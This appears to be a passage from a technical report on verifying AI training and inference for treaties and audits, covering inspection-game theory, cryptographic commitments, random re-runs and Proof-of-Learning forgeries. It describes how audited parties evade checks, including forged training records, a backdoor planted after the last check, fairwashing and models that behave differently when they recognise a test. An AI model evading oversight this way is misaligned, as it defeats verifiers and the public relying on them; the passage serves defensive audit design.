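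The verifier can escape this cycle by announcing a rate and binding itself to it. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this inspector leadership. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Maschler, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends it to provers that may violate several times. The verifier commits to a randomising device, which von Stengel calls a "roulette wheel", with a probability that the prover can verify. This probability is the same as before, g/(g + F) in the notation above, but the prover now complies. At exactly this rate the prover is indifferent, so in practice the verifier would set a slightly higher one.

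Commitment works because the verifier no longer needs the prover to cheat occasionally to make checking worthwhile. But the verifier has to keep checking a prover that it expects to be honest, year after year, and the prover has to believe that it will. A verifier that announced a checking rate of 10 per cent but secretly checked only 2 per cent would save money until the prover noticed. The verifier needs to hide only the outcome of the draw, and only until the prover can no longer change the record.

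A prover can still exploit a public rate if it sees the checks as they happen and knows how many remain. Von Stengel analyses a game in which an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer series of periods, and each visit detects only a violation in its own period. For one visit in twelve months, with g = 1 and F = 9, the formula for the inspector's best strategy gives each of the first eleven months a 1 in 21 chance of the visit and the last month a 10 in 21 chance. The prover can comply until the visit has taken place and then cheat without risk, and it gets that opportunity in 11 out of 21 cases. With two visits, it still gets a safe period in about 22 per cent of cases.

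If the prover could not see the visits, two a year would be enough, because each month would have about a 17 per cent chance of a visit, well above the 10 per cent threshold. The verifier could also drop the quota and decide separately each month whether to visit, with the chance of a visit set just over 10 per cent. The prover would then never reach a safe month, and the verifier would make only about 1.2 visits a year on average. The drawback is that the workload would be uneven, with no visits in about 28 per cent of years and three or more in about one year in nine.

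### Cheats who want to stay hidden

Random checks deter cheating only if the prover minds getting caught. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) made this assumption precise for cryptography. They studied protocols that let several parties compute something together without revealing their private data. Designers of such protocols had usually assumed either that everyone follows the instructions but tries to learn what they can from the messages, or that some parties may do anything. Protocols built on the first assumption give weak protection, and those built on the second take much more computing.

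Aumann and Lindell placed the covert adversary in between. It is willing to cheat only if it expects not to be caught, which they think describes many companies and institutions in business, politics and diplomacy. A protocol in their model has a deterrence factor ε, which means the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. A party that cheats successfully may still learn the others' secrets or distort the result.

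Aumann and Lindell's own protocol contains a random audit. One party prepares, say, ten encrypted versions of the same computation. The other picks one at random to use and looks inside the remaining nine. A party that rigs one version escapes only if the other happens to pick that one, so its risk of detection is 90 per cent, or very slightly less because of a second safeguard. Aumann and Lindell leave the choice of ε to the circumstances. The inspection game can guide that choice, since the covert adversary has no reason to cheat once ε exceeds g/(g + F).

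The threshold rises if the cheat can keep its gains after detection. Aumann and Lindell distinguish a weaker guarantee, under which a cheat may learn the other parties' data even when caught, from a stronger one, under which a caught cheat learns nothing. They compare the weaker guarantee to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. A forbidden training run may be closer to this weaker case, because the prover can copy the finished model before anyone detects the run. The average gain from cheating is then g − PF, which is negative only when P exceeds g/F. With g = 1 and F = 9, the threshold rises from 10 to about 11 per cent. If F is smaller than g, even certain detection won't deter the prover.

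Cankaya applies the idea of the covert adversary to audits of AI computing between rival states. An openly hostile state can attack a verification system as often as it likes, whereas a covert one must stay hidden every time. Cankaya concludes that covert adversaries are far easier to defend against, but notes that a state could build a copy of the verification system, practise on it in secret, and then use only the attacks that had proved reliable. Such practice might produce a forged segment that passes re-execution, but the prover still couldn't predict what the verifier will draw next. The approach stops working once a state has decided to leave the agreement and no longer cares about being caught.

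### When a cheat blames a malfunction

In the inspection game, deterrence weakens if a prover can pass off a mismatch as a malfunction. Suppose this excuse works half of the time and lets a cheating prover keep its gain. Only half of all detections then lead to a penalty, so with a gain of g = 1 and a penalty of F = 9, the required detection probability doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. If the excuse works nine times out of ten, the verifier would have to detect cheating with certainty just to make the prover indifferent between cheating and complying.

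A verifier that accepts no excuses also punishes honest provers when there are false alarms, which Avenhaus includes in the model. If an honest prover faces a false alarm with probability α and loses c each time, the threshold rises to (g + αc)/(g + F), because the prover has less reason to be honest if it may be punished anyway. In the extreme case, where the verifier punishes a false alarm as harshly as a real violation (c = 9) and false alarms occur in 20 per cent of audits, the detection probability must exceed 28 per cent instead of 10. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

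Avenhaus finds that legal behaviour can be an equilibrium despite false alarms if the inspector always inspects, chooses a suitable false-alarm rate and credibly announces it in advance. This is another form of inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces how it will interpret its measurements as well as how often it will take them.

More random checks can also help distinguish honest errors from fraud. Suppose honest work produces a mismatch once in 5,800 segments, and the verifier responds to a first mismatch by checking another 300 segments at random. An honest prover has about a 5 per cent chance of a second mismatch, while a prover that falsified 1 per cent of its segments has about a 95 per cent chance. This doesn't work for a prover that falsified only one segment, because there are no other false segments to find.

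The verifier may also have to convince others, such as other treaty members who would impose the sanctions. In Aumann and Lindell's original model, the party that detects cheating cannot prove it to outsiders. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes this as an obstacle to many practical uses. It builds on a 2012 extension by Asharov and Orlandi that produces a proof any third party can check. In an audit of AI computing, the most obvious evidence would be the prover's own record and a re-run that contradicts it, but showing the record to third parties would reveal the secrets it contains.

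### When predictable checks work better

Several results in economics favour announced or regular checks. They don't contradict the max-min argument, because they start from different assumptions about what the inspected party can do or what the inspector wants.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) considers whether schools should tell pupils what an exam will cover, using how police catch speeding drivers as an analogy. He concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard. These pupils might give up if the exam could cover anything, but they would still learn a short list of topics.

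The same logic can apply when a verifier has too few checks. Suppose it can check only 3 per cent of all segments, while the prover benefits from even one false segment and is deterred only if the chance of a check exceeds 10 per cent. A uniform draw would then deter nothing. The verifier could instead announce that it will draw all its checks from a particular set of slightly under 30 per cent of the segments, which gives each segment in the set a chance of just over 10 per cent. The prover would have no reason to falsify those segments, but it could falsify the rest without being checked.

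*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) develops this idea for policing. In its example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose them at random, everyone faces a 50 per cent risk of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. If the police instead announce that they will check every brown-eyed citizen and no one else, only the blue-eyed potential offenders commit crimes. If half the citizens have brown eyes and eye colour is unrelated to criminality, the crime rate falls from a half to a quarter.

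Whether concentrating policing works depends on how crime responds to it. If each additional unit of policing deters fewer crimes than the one before, the police should treat everyone alike. Concentration helps if light policing deters hardly anyone and heavier policing deters many. A prover with a fixed threshold is an extreme case of the latter, since it cheats whenever the probability of detection is below the threshold and complies whenever it is above.

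But Eeckhout and colleagues stress that crackdowns work only if offenders cannot easily move to the group that the police are ignoring. That holds for eye colour, which people can't change, but not within one prover's ledger, because the prover decides which segments to falsify. If the verifier announces that it will check a certain 30 per cent, the prover can falsify segments in the other 70. An audit also differs from an exam because a pupil who learns 30 per cent of the material has gained something, whereas a verifier gains little from protecting 30 per cent of the ledger if the forbidden training run fits into the rest.

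The assumption is more plausible between separate provers. A regulator with too few auditors for a whole industry might deter more violations by announcing that it will audit half of the companies thoroughly this year. But a company on the list might still rent chips from one that isn't. In a treaty between states, a single undeterred member could make the others leave.

Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory with data from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where the police announced some of their speed checks in advance. The data cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 speeding tickets between 2000 and 2003. The police named a section of motorway and a six-hour period, but not the direction, the exact location or how long the check would last. They generally hid the radar and sometimes kept a second one in reserve for an unannounced check elsewhere. Drivers therefore knew where the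 risk was higher, but the police kept the draw itself secret.

Other models deal with when to inspect. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023), an employer hires someone for a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. The employer can't see whether the employee is working, so it carries out costly inspections and fires anyone it finds shirking. It should inspect at regular intervals if work mainly brings breakthroughs closer, and at random if work mainly prevents breakdowns. This is because the employee's own actions affect how they weigh an early punishment against a late one. Complying with an agreement on AI looks more like preventing a breakdown, since the benefit of compliance is that nothing goes wrong. The developer may well be hoping for breakthroughs, but the audit isn't meant to motivate its research.

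Regular inspections also make sense if the inspector mainly wants up-to-date information, because a fixed interval prevents the long gaps that random timing would sometimes produce. But an inspector that mainly wants the inspected party to sustain its effort should keep the chance of a visit in the coming week constant, however recent the last visit was. If the chance fell after each visit, the inspected party could relax. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found that American nursing homes reduced their efforts after an inspection and increased them as the next one approached, even though inspectors didn't announce their visits.

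In an audit of past computing, an unpredictable selection of records matters much more than an unpredictable date. If the prover has already committed to a year of records, the verifier can draw from them on the same day every year without creating a period when cheating is safe, because any segment from that year can still be drawn. A predictable date is a problem only when a check shows just the present state of a site, such as which chips are in the racks or what they are running.

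Predictable schedules are also a problem for audits that rely on documents and interviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators working inside AI companies, warns that a predictable schedule could give a developer time to curate documents or influence how its staff behave. It considers unannounced random spot checks, periodic reviews, reviews after particular events and reviews at the developer's discretion, and notes that evaluators can combine them. Periodic reviews could supply regular information, while random spot checks could deter violations between reviews. The spot checks should continue at a constant rate, because if they became rarer just after a review, the developer would again know when it was unlikely to be checked.

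## Committing to the record before the draw is made

Even a draw that nobody can predict is useless if the prover can edit its record after seeing the result. In the running example, about three of the 100 false segments will be among the 300 the verifier draws. A prover that could still change its files would redo those three segments honestly and hand over 300 clean records. It could also skip the declared job, produce 300 honest segments on request, and use the computing time of the other 9,700 for something else. This would work even for training segments from the middle of a run. A re-run tests only whether the declared steps lead from the segment's starting checkpoint to its ending one, so the prover could start from any plausible weights, train for a few steps and save the result.

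The verifier therefore needs the prover to fix its whole record before the draw, ideally without seeing any of it.

### One short value for 10,000 segments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. So a verifier that holds the hash of a record can recognise the record later, but can't reconstruct it. If a record is short or predictable, though, the verifier could work out its contents by hashing every likely version until one matched. To prevent this, the prover can add a secret random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal that number only when it opens the record.

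The prover could send the verifier 10,000 hashes, one for each segment, but a Merkle tree reduces them to one. The prover joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 5,000 values. Repeating this step leaves a single 32-byte value, called the root, after 14 rounds in total. Every segment affects the root, so sending it commits the prover to the entire record.

Suppose the verifier has received the root and draws segment 4,711. The prover hands over that segment's data and two checkpoints, along with 14 hashes. The first is the hash of segment 4,712, its partner in the first round. The second covers the neighbouring pair, the third the neighbouring group of four, and so on up the tree. The verifier hashes the opened record, joins the result to the hash of segment 4,712, hashes again, and continues until it reaches the top. If the final value equals the root, this is the record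 the prover committed to, in the position the prover claimed. The verifier can then re-run the segment.

The 14 hashes take up 448 bytes and don't reveal the contents of any other segment. For a billion segments, the prover would send only 30 hashes. To pass off an altered record, the prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

### What happens if the draw comes first

If the verifier announces its 300 segments before the prover sends the root, the tree gives no protection. The prover can keep its false segments out of those 300, as it could with a known schedule, which reduces the detection probability to zero. Every opened record will still match the root and pass re-execution. The documents don't show whether the root or the draw came first, so the verifier needs its own reliable record of when the root arrived.

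If the prover learns 200 of the 300 numbers before committing, it can avoid falsifying those segments, and the detection probability falls to about 64 per cent.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to audit large training runs in which the developer commits to the record before the checks are chosen. The developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every training step and links them in a chain. The auditor signs the end of a stretch of the chain, which freezes that stretch, and only then reveals the random seed that determines the checks. Because the hashes cover individual numbers within a calculation, the auditor can also check a random selection of those numbers. If 1 per cent of the entries in a large matrix were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing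 the error.

### One party prepares, the other chooses

Cryptographers call this pattern cut-and-choose, after the way two children can share a cake fairly when one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. As Zhu, Huang and colleagues explain in *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols*, one party prepares many versions of a message, and the other checks a random selection and uses the rest.

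In a classic example, a customer wants a bank to sign a digital ten-dollar note without seeing its serial number. The customer prepares 100 sealed notes. The bank picks 99 to open and, if each is for ten dollars, signs the last one unseen. A customer who slips in one thousand-dollar note has a 1 in 100 chance of getting it signed, because the bank must leave that note closed. If the bank announced its choice before the customer sealed the notes, the trick would always work. Aumann and Lindell's protocol with ten encrypted versions of a computation follows the same pattern.

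The bank opens all but one of the notes because it relies on the one it leaves unopened. An AI auditor opens only a small share of the segments, so it will probably miss a single false one. Zhu and colleagues criticise most existing uses of cut-and-choose for fixing the number of checks in advance without considering that checking an item and using it can take very different amounts of resources.

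### Making sure the record describes real work

A commitment prevents later changes to a record but does not show that the record is true. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer that supplies all the hashes could commit to "phantom computations", which are consistent on paper but never took place. Re-running a segment shows that the declared calculation gives the declared result, but not that the prover's chips performed it at the declared time. To tie the record to the hardware, the verifier needs evidence not written by the prover.

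In the design described in the MIRI system overview by Cankaya, this evidence comes from network taps, devices that copy the traffic on the cables connecting a group of AI servers to the outside. A tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and hashes each group without interpreting its contents. Only the hashes leave the data centre. The verifier receives these commitments to the actual traffic while the work is running, so the prover cannot later substitute a false record. This works only if all communication passes through the taps, so the design also relies on guards, sensors and shielding.

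The prover has to be sure that the verifier's tap doesn't leak its secrets. A splitter in the optical fibre therefore gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, and the prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. The tap doesn't send exact times, because their last digits could carry hidden information. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives.

The prover keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which file or model reply. Without a manifest, the verifier could only challenge long stretches of traffic and hope they contained complete files. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, since opening the records shows whether the labels are correct.

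The system exists only as a working draft. The open problems Cankaya lists include installing the taps, powering them and giving them a secure way to raise an alarm.

### Opening a record behind closed doors

The verifier can challenge a random selection of hashes at any later time. In Cankaya's preferred version, the challenge enters a closed auditing environment inside the prover's data centre through a one-way data link. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details needed for an exact re-run. The environment contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

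Each cluster reassembles the files, checks them against the hashes and the manifest, and re-runs the declared work. It then assesses whether the agreement allowed that work. The clusters compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the environment only if they match. If there is no problem, the result may contain only the hashes the verifier asked about.

A cluster may need fast AI chips that its own side doesn't trust. In that case, a small trusted computer gives the chips the inputs but withholds the result that the prover declared, so a rigged chip can't simply copy it.

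Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover has failed the challenge outright.
- If the record matches but the re-run gives a different result, the two sides must investigate. The prover may have declared the wrong work or the wrong technical details, or the equipment may have malfunctioned.
- If the clusters disagree with one another, no result leaves the environment and the disagreement itself triggers an investigation.

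If a missing record is treated like a refusal to open one, an honest prover could fail an audit because it lost data. As with false alarms, if more than about one record in 5,800 were affected, the prover's risk of failing an audit of 300 records would exceed 5 per cent. It would therefore need reliable backups.

Disagreements between clusters are also a security risk. A dishonest verifier could make its cluster fail on purpose and learn one bit of information about the secret data from whether it failed. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on how many such faults they will tolerate.

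### Returning to old records

As long as the hashes and the original records survive, the verifier can draw from them again. If 0.1 per cent of the segments are false, a first audit of 300 segments has a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one. A second independent draw of 300 from the same record raises the overall chance to 45 per cent.

Cankaya also wants the verifier to re-examine old records with newer software. A prover that uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose may find wording that today's screening software overlooks. If the verifier can return in five years with better software, the prover has to anticipate what that software will miss. Late discovery won't undo the harm, but the prover can never be sure that a violation will stay undetected.

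Committing to the record before the draw works better for text than for training, because checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights, are very large. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy at each of 100 training steps would take 81 terabytes. They propose keeping only the most recent copies. For the auditor to draw from the whole run, the developer would have to keep everything or save occasional checkpoints with enough detail to recalculate exactly what happened between them.

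### Drawing while training continues

Another way to save storage is to make the draw during training and delete whatever the verifier did not select. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for scientists who check each other's models. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the prover builds a Merkle tree over that epoch's segments and posts the root to a shared ledger that nobody can secretly alter. A random value generated only afterwards, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments the verifier will re-run. The prover keeps those and deletes the rest. *SciCheck* estimates that this cuts peak storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what it would otherwise be.

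The checks were tested on three kinds of small neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, trained on particle physics data, photos of cats and dogs, and handwritten digits. The main experiment had 1,620 training runs. In the dishonest ones, the prover tampered with the training updates, corrupted some of the data, or trained for only part of the run and fabricated the rest. The verifier re-ran ten random segments of 50 steps each and compared the run's statistics with those of its own reference run.

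SciCheck achieved F1 scores of 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 on the three kinds of network. F1 combines the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that were rejected. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40. SciCheck rejected 4.4 per cent of honest runs for the network trained on photos and none for the other two.

Nearly all of this accuracy came from the random re-runs. The statistical tests could not distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, because the simulated forger had copied its statistics from real training. The re-runs caught every run with altered updates or corrupted data, because the tampering affected every segment. When the prover had fabricated a tenth of each run, 31 to 47 per cent of the runs passed; the detection formula predicts 35 per cent for ten draws. With 30 per cent fabricated, 2 to 4 per cent passed,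 and with half fabricated, none did. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting fabrication in a tenth of a run, the verifier would need to check 29 segments.

Re-running ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again. Most of that time went to the verifier's reference run, which it used for the statistical tests and to decide how much rounding error to tolerate. On the photo network, this tolerance was sometimes too loose. One forger passed even though the verifier had drawn a segment in which only 35 of the 50 steps were real.

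Nguyen and colleagues also found a weakness in their own schedule. If the verifier makes exactly ten draws and reveals them one epoch at a time, the prover can count them and, after the tenth, fabricate the rest of the run without risk, just as the prover in von Stengel's game can cheat safely after the last visit. In a run of 25 epochs, all ten draws will fall before the final epoch about two times out of three. The prover could then use that epoch to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The researchers did not test this attack. They had not implemented the ledger commitments, and their simulated provers ignored the draws.

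As a remedy, they suggest deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, always with the same probability. The audited party could then learn nothing about later draws from earlier ones, though the number of checks would vary from run to run.

A prover could also commit to the segments of one honest run and then submit a different model. To catch this, the verifier can check that each segment's final weights have the same hash as the next segment's initial weights, and that the last hash matches the submitted model's. It can check every segment this way because comparing hashes doesn't require rerunning them.

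### Linking neighbouring blocks

AFTUNE, a system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has such links built in. It is designed for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a proprietary model, that is, to train it further on the customer's data. The provider is the prover, and the customer is the verifier. Since the customer may not see the model's weights, the re-runs take place on the provider's side in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor. The customer can confirm remotely which software is running in the enclave.

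A large model doesn't fit into an enclave, so AFTUNE divides the work into blocks by layer as well as by time. A model processes its input in a sequence of layers, and one block might cover four of them for eight training steps. The provider saves and hashes only the values at the edges of each block, and sends the hashes to the customer. Neighbouring blocks share an edge and therefore a hash, so a false value at an edge will make at least one of the two blocks fail unless the provider falsifies the next block too. The chain begins with the customer's data and a hash of the original model, which the provider must publish before the two sides sign a contract. AFTUNE checks inference the same way, treating each request as a single step.

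SciCheck's experiments used far smaller models. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, AFTUNE's recording added 11 to 36 per cent to training time, depending on block size, and 4 to 15 per cent to inference time. With medium-sized blocks, fine-tuning the Llama model on 2,048 examples produced 146 gigabytes of records, which would come to about 7 terabytes for 100,000 examples.

Jin and colleagues calculated how well different draws would work on the Llama model. If the provider skips a quarter of the training steps, checking 5 per cent of the blocks has an 87 per cent chance of detecting this. If it corrupts a tenth of the training examples, a uniform draw of 20 per cent of all blocks has only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it, because the corruption shows up only in the blocks where data enters the model. Checking 10 per cent of those input blocks raises the chance to 98 per cent. But if the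 provider learned that the customer checked only input blocks, it could tamper with the other blocks.

Jin and colleagues recommend that the customer wait until the provider has submitted all its commitments before selecting any blocks. If checks begin during training, the provider can watch when the enclave is active and work out how often the customer checks and which blocks it prefers. Waiting prevents this, but the provider then has to store the records for the entire job, or enough checkpoints to reconstruct them. For customers who start earlier, they advise changing strategy often, or drawing blocks uniformly so that the provider has no preference to discover.

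## How an audited party exploits checks it can predict

A commitment stops the prover from changing its record after the draw, but the prover can still plan the record around checks it can predict. It might predict any of four things, and each needs a different remedy.

| What the prover foresees | What it can do | What removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the verifier will check | Do those items honestly and falsify the rest | A random draw after the prover has committed to its record |
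| When the verifier will check | Clean up beforehand and resume afterwards | Checks of committed past records, or visits that are equally likely every day |
| When the verifier will run out of checks | Wait, then cheat | A separate random decision for each item, or one draw after all the work has ended |
| What a check looks like | Treat checks better than ordinary work | Checks drawn from ordinary work that the prover has already finished |

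An audited party may know which items won't be checked because someone has leaked the list of inspection targets. A published selection rule is just as useful to it if its own actions determine what the rule selects. Even a random draw fails if it depends on data that the audited party can keep altering until it gets a result it wants. Cryptographers call this grinding.

### A rule that selected the largest steps

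The best-studied example of such a rule comes from Proof-of-Learning, the scheme that Shavit's proposal for sampling chips builds on. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed the scheme so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves, for instance after someone had stolen it. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and the verifier re-runs some of the intervals between them.

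To save computing, the verifier re-runs only the few intervals in each epoch where the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training usually changes the weights in small steps, whereas a forger who takes shortcuts will probably leave a large jump somewhere.

They tested the rule against a thief who has a finished model but no record of its training. The thief briefly trains a new model from scratch to get a genuine beginning, trains the stolen model a little further to get a genuine end, and joins the two records. The only false step is the jump from the new model to the stolen one. In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each, a verifier that re-ran 200 random steps would have a 1 in 390 chance of picking that step. But the jump was much larger than any honest step, so a verifier that re-ran the largest step of each epoch would find it with the same amount of computing.

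The predictable rule works far better than a random draw against a forger who doesn't adapt to it. But Jia and colleagues warned that a prover that knew the number of checks per epoch could make at least that many genuine steps unusually large. They suggested checking more steps, adding some random checks, or periodically testing the model's performance, which such large steps would probably damage.

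### Five decoys per epoch

The following year, all seven designers of the scheme and a new lead author showed that the attack works, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023). Their forger knows the finished weights, the selection rule and the number of checks. In each epoch, the forger does just enough genuine training to produce the required number of large steps, then fills the rest of the record with invented checkpoints that change more gradually. The verifier ranks the steps by size and checks the largest, which are genuine, so it finds nothing wrong.

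The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, and two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 small training pictures. With five checks per epoch, the forger steered the verifier to the five decoys every time. Checking a sixth step would have exposed the forgery, but a forger who knew about the sixth check could have added a sixth decoy.

Fang and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on its input. A genuine training step takes about three. If the prover saves a checkpoint every k steps and s checkpoints per epoch, and the verifier makes Q checks per epoch, the forgery takes an average of 3kQ/s + 1 forward passes per checkpoint, while honest training takes 3k. With a checkpoint after every step (k = 1, s = 390) and five checks (Q = 5), the forgery takes about 1.04 forward passes per checkpoint instead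 of 3, or 35 per cent of the computation of honest training. Genuine training accounts for only 1.3 of those 35 percentage points, and the rest goes to inventing checkpoints, which the formula overestimates by design. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the forgery would take about 16 per cent as much computation as honest training.

Random checks would have caught this forger almost immediately, because 385 of every 390 steps are false and a single check would have a nearly 99 per cent chance of hitting one.

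The two ways of selecting steps therefore complement each other. With five checks per epoch, a verifier could re-run the four largest steps and one random step, which would make 200 random checks over 200 epochs. To keep the chance of being caught by the random checks below 10 per cent, the prover could falsify only about 40 of the 78,000 steps, so it would have to do nearly all of the training honestly. A thief who joined two records at a single point would probably escape the random checks, but the check of the largest steps could still catch the jump. In general, a verifier can use a known rule to pick out suspicious items as long as random checks cover everything else.

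Fang and colleagues are wary of all partial checks. A subset of steps could fully represent a training run only if any false step in the run guaranteed a false step in the subset. Nobody knows how to find such a subset without taking the whole run. A random draw doesn't solve this problem, but it lets the verifier calculate how likely it is to miss something.

### A flaw that random selection does not cure

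The scheme also has a weakness unrelated to how the verifier selects its checks. To allow for rounding noise, the verifier accepts a re-run that ends within a fixed distance of the saved weights. A prover can exploit this by declaring a run in which the weights barely change between checkpoints. The change it declares and the change in the re-run are then both smaller than the permitted error, so the difference between them is usually too small to fail the check, whatever data the prover claims to have used. The prover can therefore present a gradual path from random weights to a stolen model without having done any training.

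Fang and colleagues tested this forgery on the same two models, and it passed even though the verifier re-ran every step, so a better random draw or a larger sample would not help. The forgery took less than a fortieth of the computation needed for an earlier one by Zhang and colleagues. The earlier forgery exploited the same flaw but worked only if the prover could choose the spacing between checkpoints.

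To fix this, Fang and colleagues tried a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the step. The verifier then rejected both forgeries. In all five test runs, it still accepted an honest model trained at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, which makes the steps smaller. But the researchers could not prove that the new tolerance would stop every other forgery, and they concluded that nobody could yet build a provably secure version of Proof-of-Learning.

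The original scheme is now mainly of historical interest, because later designs have changed the parts that failed. SciCheck and the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues both draw their checks at random from a record that the prover has already committed to. Fang and colleagues recommended that the prover commit to its training data in advance and timestamp the whole record. Bit-exact replay would remove the tolerance, if it works for large training runs.

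Anchuri and colleagues check inference along randomly drawn paths through the model. Every path passes through the late layers, where a substitute model's values tend to differ from the original's, but the prover can't predict which points the verifier will check there.

### Timetables and limited budgets

Suppose a verifier inspects what a data centre's chips are running on the first day of every month. A prover that needs one day to hide a forbidden job and another to restart it loses three days in 30, a tenth of its computing time, but runs no risk of being caught. If each day instead had a 1 in 30 chance of an unannounced inspection, the verifier would make the same number of visits on average, but a forbidden job that ran for 30 days would have a 64 per cent chance of being inspected at least once. If the prover had a day's notice of each visit, it could still hide the job every time,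 even if the dates were random.

A prover that can count the checks may also learn when the verifier has none left, as SciCheck's designers found. The prover may even be able to make the verifier run out sooner. If the verifier responds to each mismatch with another 300 re-runs, a prover could cause harmless-looking mismatches in true segments until the verifier runs out of computing time, and then falsify its record. An agreement could prevent this by making the prover pay for follow-up checks and by reserving part of the budget for random checks alone.

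### Test requests that look like tests

A verifier might check which model a provider serves by sending it test questions. Even if the provider can't predict when the tests will come, it can cheat if it recognises them, by answering them with the model it declared and all other questions with a cheaper one. Anchuri and colleagues mention a related practice called fairwashing, in which a provider uses a biased model for its customers but an unbiased one during an audit.

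A provider might recognise a test question by the account that sends it, the time of day, or wording taken from a published benchmark. Mistaking 1 per cent of its customers' questions for tests does the provider little harm, since it only has to give those customers the better answers too. Overlooking many real tests is riskier. Suppose that the provider uses the cheaper model for half of the questions that look ordinary, and that the verifier sends 300 test questions and can always recognise an answer from the cheaper model. The detection probability is 78 per cent if the provider overlooks 1 per cent of the tests, and 14 per cent if it overlooks 0.1 per cent. If all the tests come from one account that the provider knows about, it might not overlook any.

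Cryptographic proofs alone don't solve this problem, because a provider that recognises a test can run the declared model for it and supply a genuine proof.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen did the same thing with cars. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected when certain diesel cars were undergoing an emissions test and turned their emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of harmful nitrogen oxides, and those with 3.0-litre engines emitted up to nine times the permitted amount. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 sold in the United States.

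The official tests had not revealed the software in all that time. Regulators uncovered it only after an independent analysis raised questions about the cars' emissions, according to the trade association NACS in *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*. The EPA issued its first notice of violation on September 18, 2015. A week later, it told all manufacturers that its testing would include additional evaluations designed to look for such software, as The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reported.

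In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, together about $7,300 per car. But the size of a penalty matters little to a company that expects to escape it. In the inspection game, a company that thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of being caught is deterred only if the penalty is more than 99 times what it would gain by cheating.

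The Volkswagen cars that regulators tested contained the same software as the cars that customers drove, so if the company had given regulators a cryptographic hash of the software in advance, every car would have matched it. Such a commitment can therefore expose a provider that swaps one model for another during a test, but not a provider that uses a single model which behaves differently when it detects a test. To find that kind of cheating, the verifier has to examine the model's behaviour in ordinary use or find the mechanism that changes its behaviour during tests.

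### Drawing the tests from real traffic

A verifier can avoid sending recognisable tests by checking requests that customers have already made. The provider answers its customers as usual and commits to a log of the requests and replies. The verifier later selects requests from the log at random and re-runs them with the declared model. The provider cannot have given the selected requests special treatment, because nobody had selected them when it answered.

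This works only if the log contains the replies customers received. Otherwise the provider could send one reply and record another. Doing so wouldn't save computing, because the provider would still have to run the declared model on every request to produce log entries that pass. But a provider that wants to hide a forbidden model might accept the extra computing. The verifier could prevent this by comparing the log with network traffic recorded by taps, or with signed copies of the replies that customers have kept. Either comparison would also help reveal requests that the provider left out of the log. Since the log contains customers' private questions, the re-runs would have to take place in a closed environment like the one Cankaya proposes.

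Real traffic also contains only the questions that customers ask. If a verifier wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, it probably has to ask its own questions. It could use random re-runs of past traffic to confirm which model the provider serves, and then test an identical copy of that model openly. This would prevent the provider from substituting a better-behaved model for the test, but the model itself might still behave differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's software did. The verifier should therefore also check the content of the ordinary replies it samples.

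### How MLPerf deals with known tests

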